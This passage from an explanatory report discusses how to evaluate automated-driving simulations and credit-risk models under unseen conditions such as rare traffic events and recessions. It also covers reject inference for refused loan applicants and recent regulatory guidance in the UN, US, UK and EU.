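Testers also have to synchronise the track runs with the simulation. If a recording starts 0.2 seconds late, a car travelling at 20 metres per second appears four metres out of place, even if the simulation is perfect. The paper's results are preliminary, and agreement between the simulation and the track runs cannot confirm a crash rate. A few dozen planned runs show whether the simulated brakes and sensors work like the real ones, but they don't measure how often drivers on public roads brake suddenly or run red lights.

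The accuracy of a simulated crash rate depends on the traffic model, and a small error in the model can greatly change the estimated probability of a rare event. Suppose a crash happens only when the driver ahead brakes harder than a certain limit, and braking strength follows a normal distribution. If the limit is 4.26 standard deviations above the average in the simulation, the estimated probability is about 1 in 100,000. If the standard deviation among real drivers is 10% larger, the limit is only 3.87 standard deviations above the average, and the true probability is about 5 in 100,000.

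The same error would be easy to overlook in ordinary traffic. About 18% of drivers would brake harder than one simulated standard deviation above the average, compared with 16% in the simulation. Running more simulations would not help, because the estimate would converge on the wrong answer. With a relative error of 10%, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.8 to 1.2 in 100,000, far below the true figure.

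A traffic model's errors multiply when a crash requires several unusual events. If the model simulates each of three independent events half as often as it really occurs, the estimated rate of crashes that require all three will be an eighth of the true rate. Driving styles also differ between countries, so a traffic model fitted to American drivers may be wrong for India even if it is accurate for the United States.

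An evaluator can compare the traffic model with human driving before using it to test software. The model passes a difficult check if its simulated human drivers crash about as often as real ones at the same junction. Yan and colleagues (2023) built such a simulation in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* and found that the rates and types of crashes closely matched real data. This match is stronger evidence of the model's accuracy than traffic that looks realistic. But people may behave differently near a driverless car, and only recordings of driverless cars can show whether they do.

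When no such check is possible, the evaluator should repeat the estimate with several plausible traffic models and report the range. Comparing two versions of the software in the same simulator is more reliable than estimating a crash rate, because some of the simulator's errors affect both versions equally. The comparison can still mislead if one version has learned to exploit something that only simulated drivers do, such as always giving way.

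### What regulators accept

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a United Nations body, approved the first global rules for automated driving systems. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a record of the forum's proceedings, lists 12 parties that voted for the global technical regulation, including China, the European Union, Japan and the United States. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

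The vote did not itself change any country's law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country that signed the underlying agreement is expected to start incorporating all or part of the regulation into its own rules. A country that decides it cannot must explain why in writing.

The forum also approved a parallel regulation under an older agreement, whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules would probably enter into force in about a month. However, a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the agreement's members six months to object to this second regulation, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. It will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object.

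Under the new rules, a manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent person. According to UN News, the evidence must combine simulation with track tests and trials on real roads. The manufacturer presents this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to the tests that support it. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) adds that regulators will audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions.

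The rules do not specify how accurate a simulator must be. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, an amendment proposed shortly before the vote requires manufacturers to document the purpose and limits of each set of simulation tools. London, in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, says the draft also required estimates of numerical error and an explanation of any difference between simulated and real results. The quality of the simulation had to be proportionate to the risk. London works for rFpro, which sells simulation software and so benefits from strict requirements, but he too points out that the draft set no required level of realism.

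Outside assessors may also be able to use simulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, in April 2026 the European Commission proposed an explanation of the rules under which assessors could run their confirmatory tests virtually, as long as the tests stayed within what the simulation tools can represent. The European Union already has criteria for judging virtual test results when it approves fully automated vehicles.

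This flexibility is reasonable while there is no agreed measure of simulator quality, but it makes assessment difficult. Two manufacturers could report the same crash rate from traffic models of very different accuracy, so an assessor would have to examine how each company checked its model against real driving, especially in rare situations.

The United States voted for the global regulation but has no performance standard of its own for automated driving. NHTSA announced on 10 March 2026 that it had begun work on one. By law, such a standard must be practicable, and both its terms and its test procedures must be objective. A general requirement that a simulator be credible might not be specific enough. NHTSA could instead prescribe a fixed set of simulated scenarios, but manufacturers might then tune their software to those scenarios. The agency is also studying how to verify and validate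 simulation models.

The National Academies set out a research agenda rather than a standard for accepting simulated evidence. They call for better tools to generate scenarios and better methods for evaluating complete systems throughout their working lives. They also warn that high-level performance measures are generally not enough to judge safety, and that designers struggle to anticipate the new situations a system will meet.

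One of its proposals fits closely with the methods for hypothetical shifts. Researchers would divide a task into scenarios, state how severe the harm could be in each, and require the total risk to stay below a limit across a range of scenario frequencies. Suppose simulation puts a car's crash rate at 1 per million miles on dry roads and 20 per million in heavy rain, and the limit is 3 per million. If 5% of driving is in heavy rain, the overall rate is 1.95 per million. It reaches the limit when heavy rain makes up about 10.5% of driving. An operator could compare that figure with a new city's weather records before sending any cars there, provided the simulated crash rate in heavy rain is right.

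## Testing lending and pricing models against economic scenarios

A lender whose records come from years of low unemployment has no data on how its credit model would perform in a recession. It can instead describe a recession, estimate what it would do to borrowers, and recalculate the results:

1. The evaluator chooses a path for the economy. For example, unemployment rises from 4% to 9%, interest rates rise by two percentage points and house prices fall by 20%.
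2. The evaluator estimates how the mix of borrowers would change.
3. The evaluator estimates how often each kind of borrower would then default.
4. The evaluator recalculates defaults, losses and mistaken approvals.

### A worked example

Suppose a model sorts a lender's borrowers into three risk bands.

| Risk band | Share of borrowers now | Share in the recession | Default rate now | Default rate in the recession |
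|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 40% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Middle | 30% | 35% | 4% | 6% |
| High | 10% | 25% | 12% | 18% |
| All borrowers | 100% | 100% | 3.0% | 7.2% |

The mix would change in this way if a third of the low band and half of the middle band moved to the next riskier band. With the old default rate in each band, the new mix has an overall default rate of 0.40 × 1% + 0.35 × 4% + 0.25 × 12% = 4.8%. This is ordinary reweighting, which counts each high-band borrower 2.5 times and each low-band borrower 0.67 times, so 1,000 borrowers have an effective sample size of about 769.

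If each band's default rate also rises by half, the overall rate reaches 7.2%. Reweighting the bands cannot capture this increase, because borrowers in the same band now default more often. The lender needs an economic model or a judgement to estimate it.

The two changes also reinforce each other. The new mix alone adds 1.8 percentage points and the higher rates alone add 1.5, but together they add 4.2. An evaluator who tested them separately and added the results would underestimate their combined effect.

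Suppose the lender earns $300 on each repaid loan and loses $5,700 on each default. For every 1,000 borrowers, defaults cost $171,000 in a normal year and $410,400 in the recession. If the loans are mortgages, falling house prices also reduce what the lender recovers by selling a home. If this raised the loss to $7,600 per default, defaults in the recession would cost $547,200, or 3.2 times the normal figure.

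With the original loss of $5,700, the lender breaks even when 300 / (300 + 5,700) = 5% of borrowers default. It therefore approves applicants in the low and middle bands and refuses those in the high band. Suppose 1,000 people with the recession's mix apply, 350 of them in the middle band. Approving these 350 earns $21,000 at a default rate of 4% and loses $21,000 at 6%. The evaluator can report that these approvals lose money once the middle band's default rate rises by more than a quarter, from 4% to above 5%.

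A pricing model can fail in the same scenario. To cover expected losses on a middle-band loan, the lender must charge $228 at a default rate of 4% and $342 at 6%, but it cannot raise the price of fixed-rate loans it has already made. A company that prices houses, as Zillow Offers did, can run a similar test with falling resale prices instead of rising defaults.

### Where the higher default rates come from

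An economic model uses data from past years to estimate how defaults respond to unemployment, interest rates and house prices. Suppose each additional percentage point of unemployment is estimated to add 0.08 to a borrower's log-odds of default. A five-point rise in unemployment then multiplies the odds by about 1.49. The three default rates rise to about 1.5%, 5.9% and 16.9%. The overall rate in the recession is 6.9%, close to the 7.2% that came from raising every rate by half.

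However, the estimate of 0.08 may be inaccurate. If the true figure is 0.04, the overall rate is 5.8%, and if it is 0.12, the rate is 8.2%. Records of a million borrowers do not establish the true figure if they cover only one recession, because they show the effects of only that recession. An evaluator should report the range and say how many recessions the estimate is based on.

Reweighting also assumes that borrowers who drop into a band behave like those already in it. Someone who has just lost a job after years of prompt payment may recover sooner than someone with a long history of missed payments, or may have less experience of living on very little. A lender can check this assumption in records of an earlier downturn by comparing borrowers who had recently dropped into a band with the rest of that band.

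### How credit models performed in 2008 and 2020

In *A Spatio-Temporal Machine Learning Model for Mortgage Credit Risk*, Kündig and Sigrist (2024) tested five models on 538,942 American mortgages from Freddie Mac, a company that buys and guarantees home loans. They fitted the models to data up to 2007 and forecast which borrowers would default in 2008. They then repeatedly added a year of data and forecast the next year, up to 2022.

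The models' AUROCs averaged between 0.768 and 0.777 over the 15 years. The AUROC stayed high during the financial crisis around 2008, but in 2020 it fell considerably for every model before recovering. Kündig and Sigrist suggest that lockdowns caused people to default for very different reasons than in normal times or in 2008.

Their definition of default may also have contributed. They count a loan as defaulted once payments are 90 days late, and in 2020 a US law let many borrowers pause their mortgage payments. Some of the loans recorded as defaults may therefore have been paused under that law. A scenario with only unemployment, interest rates and house prices would have missed this.

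Forecasting total losses was harder than ranking borrowers, even in the financial crisis. The linear models overestimated losses in 2009 and underestimated them in 2010. Models that combined many decision trees with a measure of local risk came closer to actual losses, in some cases by almost $1 billion. After the jump in defaults in 2020, all five models predicted very high losses for 2021 that did not occur. The models that let local risk change over time overestimated the most, because they carried the 2020 shock forward.

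Two studies of American consumers also cover the 2008 recession. In *Predicting Consumer Default* (2019), a deep learning model ranked borrowers about equally well from year to year, but it somewhat underpredicted defaults at the height of the recession. *Credit Scores* (2024) compares a machine learning model with a conventional credit score. The model's AUROC, converted from the study's Gini coefficients, was about 0.90 until late 2008 and 0.92 afterwards. The credit score's AUROC, converted the same way, was above 0.85 until early 2011, when it fell to about 0.845.

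These results suggest that a model can keep ranking borrowers well in a recession while its predicted default rates are too low. A lender that uses those rates to set prices or reserves should test them separately from the AUROC. The events of 2020 show that the ranking can also fail.

*Predicting Credit Spreads and Ratings with Machine Learning* (2025) provides some evidence about pricing. In China between 2020 and 2022, machine learning models predicted credit spreads, the additional interest that riskier companies pay to borrow, better than a traditional model based on credit ratings. But the researchers trained the machine learning models on a moving six-month window, so the models kept learning from the pandemic. The result supports frequent refitting but provides little evidence about a model that a lender fitted in 2019 and left unchanged.

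Any such test must train the model on earlier data and test it on later data. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier research that mixing loans from different periods can leak information. For example, a model trained partly on loans from 2020 can't be fairly tested on that year's shock, because its training data already reflects it.

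### Applicants whom the lender refused

In the worked example, the high band's default rate of 12% comes from approved borrowers whose scores later fell. The lender refuses new applicants in that band, so it never learns whether they would have repaid. If 18% of the 250 high-band applicants in the recession would default, the lender is turning away 205 people who would repay, but it cannot check either figure. Waiting will show whether loans that have yet to fall due are repaid, but it cannot help here because these applicants never received loans.

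In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) warn that testing a model only on accepted applicants overstates its performance, because an earlier model scored those applicants as the safest.

*The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) examines 9,780 applications to a German bank. The bank accepted 4,000, of which 169 (4.2%) defaulted. Because no one can observe whether the refused applicants would have repaid, the default rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 1.7%, if all of those refused would have repaid, to 61%, if none would.

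More records of the same kind would not narrow this range. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example in which outcomes are known for only a quarter of people, and half of that quarter have the outcome. One model predicts that nobody has it and another that everybody does. Each is wrong for half of the known cases, so they appear equally accurate on those cases. If nobody in the rest of the population has the outcome, the first model is wrong for 12.5% of all people and the second for 87.5%. If everybody in the rest has it, the figures are reversed.

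**Reject inference** fills in the missing outcomes with estimates. In a method called parcelling, the lender groups refused applicants by score and assumes they are riskier than accepted applicants with the same score. If 12% of the accepted group defaulted, the lender might label 18% of the refused group as defaults. The result depends on the choice of 18%, which the lender cannot confirm from the data.

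A more ambitious method uses a shadow variable, a characteristic that predicts default but has no influence of its own on the lender's decision. Such a variable would let a statistician separate the risk of the refused applicants from the lender's reasons for refusing them. Bücker co-wrote an earlier study of the German bank that used the number of months at the current address as the shadow variable, but has now found that this number had almost no relation to default. Its test statistic was 0.33, compared with the usual minimum of 10.

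None of the bank's other 12 characteristics would have worked either. Only the credit bureau score predicted default strongly enough, at 16.8, but it was also one of the strongest influences on the bank's decision. Bücker argues that this overlap is unavoidable because a lender that wants to avoid defaults will use whatever predicts them. The weights in the earlier analysis were also so uneven that the effective sample size was 154.

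He found the same problem in 1.8 million applications that LendingClub, an American online lender, received in 2014. The lowest credit score among funded loans was 662, and 66% of the declined applications had lower scores. These applicants have no overlap with the funded borrowers, so reweighting the funded loans cannot show how the declined applicants would have repaid.

Some checks on refused applicants do not use repayment outcomes. *AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a model for lending to small businesses in Malaysia, which rated 256 of 264 refused applicants high risk and none low risk. The paper concludes that the refusals reflected genuine credit risk, but the test shows only that the model's ratings match the lender's past decisions, because nobody observed whether these businesses would have repaid.

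Kozodoi and colleagues use guesses about refused applicants to evaluate a model rather than train it. Their method gives each refused applicant a prior probability of default, randomly draws an outcome from it, and scores the model on accepted and refused applicants together. It repeats this many times and averages the scores. The average can be wrong if the prior probabilities are wrong.

A lender had approved some loans at random, so the methods could be checked against real outcomes. Reject inference brought only modest improvements. Using the new evaluation method to decide what share of applicants to approve raised profit by about 8%, so this lender gained more from measuring performance better than from trying to repair the training data.

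**Bounds** give a range instead of a single guess. Mansouri limits how far the odds of the outcome can differ between hidden and observed cases with the same characteristics. As a simplified example, suppose the odds of default among the German bank's refused applicants were between a third and three times the odds among accepted applicants. The default rate among all applicants would then be between 2.6% and 8.6%. A bank could get a better answer by applying the limit within each risk band, but it would still have to justify the factor of three.

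Mansouri also shows which hidden outcomes are most worth recovering. His measure of uncertainty concerns the conditional value at risk, the average loss among the worst cases. For each hidden case, the reduction in uncertainty per dollar is

*s* × |*d*| / (β × κ),

where *s* is the width of the range of possible default probabilities, and *d* is how much the loss beyond a chosen threshold depends on whether the person defaults. β is the share of cases that count as the worst, and κ is the cost of learning the outcome. In experiments that hid known loan repayments, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this order removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty. Recovering the same number at random removed 16%.

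A lender can sometimes learn from a credit bureau whether a refused applicant repaid a loan elsewhere. That loan may have had a different size or interest rate, and the data will not include applicants whom every lender refused.

**Randomised approvals** provide real outcomes for applicants a lender would normally refuse. If the lender approves a random 5% of them, each one represents 20 in the evaluation. Using the earlier figures and assuming that 12% default, 1,000 such loans would cost the lender $420,000 after the profit on those repaid. The lender could then estimate the default rate to within about two percentage points. A hundred loans would cost $42,000, but the margin would be more than six points.

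The lender also has to consider the borrowers, since a default can damage their credit records for years. Random approvals in a good year replace the guess in the first part of the scenario test, but they do not show how these borrowers would repay in a recession, so the evaluator still has to estimate how much default rates would rise.

### Lenders that change the market

A lender's model can change the economy in which it operates, much as a car's driving software can change what the next driver does. If many lenders run the scenario above and stop lending to the middle band, borrowers who had planned to replace an expensive loan with a cheaper one cannot do so, and some default. Lenders then sell more homes, house prices fall further, and more owners owe more than their homes are worth. Kündig and Sigrist cite research in which foreclosures reduced the prices of neighbouring houses, mostly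 within 300 feet.

An evaluator can add a simple allowance for this. If every ten defaults lead to two more, and those lead to others in the same proportion, the 72 defaults per 1,000 borrowers become 72 / (1 − 0.2) = 90. The assumed rate of two further defaults for every ten is difficult to justify.

Raising prices can backfire in a similar way. If the lender charges everyone more and half of its low-band customers move to a competitor, the default rate among those who remain rises from 7.2% to 8.6%, even though nobody has become less likely to repay.

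A small randomised trial of prices or approvals can measure how customers respond to one lender, but not what happens when all lenders tighten lending at once, because the rest of the market operates as usual during the trial. The evaluator should therefore run the scenario several times with different assumptions about competitors and government support.

### What regulators ask for

For 15 years, the main US guidance on banks' models was a letter known as SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). It warned that loss estimates can become too optimistic in good times, because the data may not reflect stressed conditions. The detailed requests are in its attachment, which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted in 2017 and publishes as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk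 Management* (2024).

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced this guidance. The Federal Reserve's new letter is SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

| Subject | SR 11-7 and its attachment | SR 26-2 and its attachment |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | Check the effect of small changes in inputs, including several at once | Not mentioned |
| Stress tests of a model | Try extreme inputs and scenarios outside ordinary expectations | Not mentioned |
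| Outcomes analysis | Compare forecasts with real outcomes, using a range of tests | Compare forecasts with real outcomes, in a form that suits the model and the data |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |

The new attachment suggests testing a model on data from a later period than its training data and comparing alternative assumptions. A scenario test would be one way to compare assumptions, but a bank could follow the attachment without running one. Outcomes analysis cannot replace a scenario test because it needs real outcomes, which do not exist for a recession that has not happened.

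SR 26-2 is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance covers most machine learning, including ordinary credit models, but excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence.

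The OCC bulletin that announced the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models. The bulletin says the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use AI.

Banks still have a separate reason to study recessions. In 2012 the Federal Reserve and the other two agencies issued guidance on using stress tests to prepare for adverse outcomes, and SR 26-2 does not list it among the letters it replaces. But a recession stress test relies on models of defaults and losses. If those models fail in a recession, the bank may wrongly appear safe.

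The Bank of England's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The Bank of England expects these banks to test models on data from a variety of economic conditions and on plausible future scenarios, and to find the conditions under which performance would become unacceptable. This is close to the stability approach, which starts from an acceptable loss and looks for the smallest change that would push losses above that level.

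The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. This category does not include systems that assess companies. A provider must manage risks, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people the system is for, which may be hard to show when lenders have outcomes only for the applicants they accepted. The Act also requires accuracy and robustness, but it does not prescribe a recession scenario.

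These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027, and to high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.
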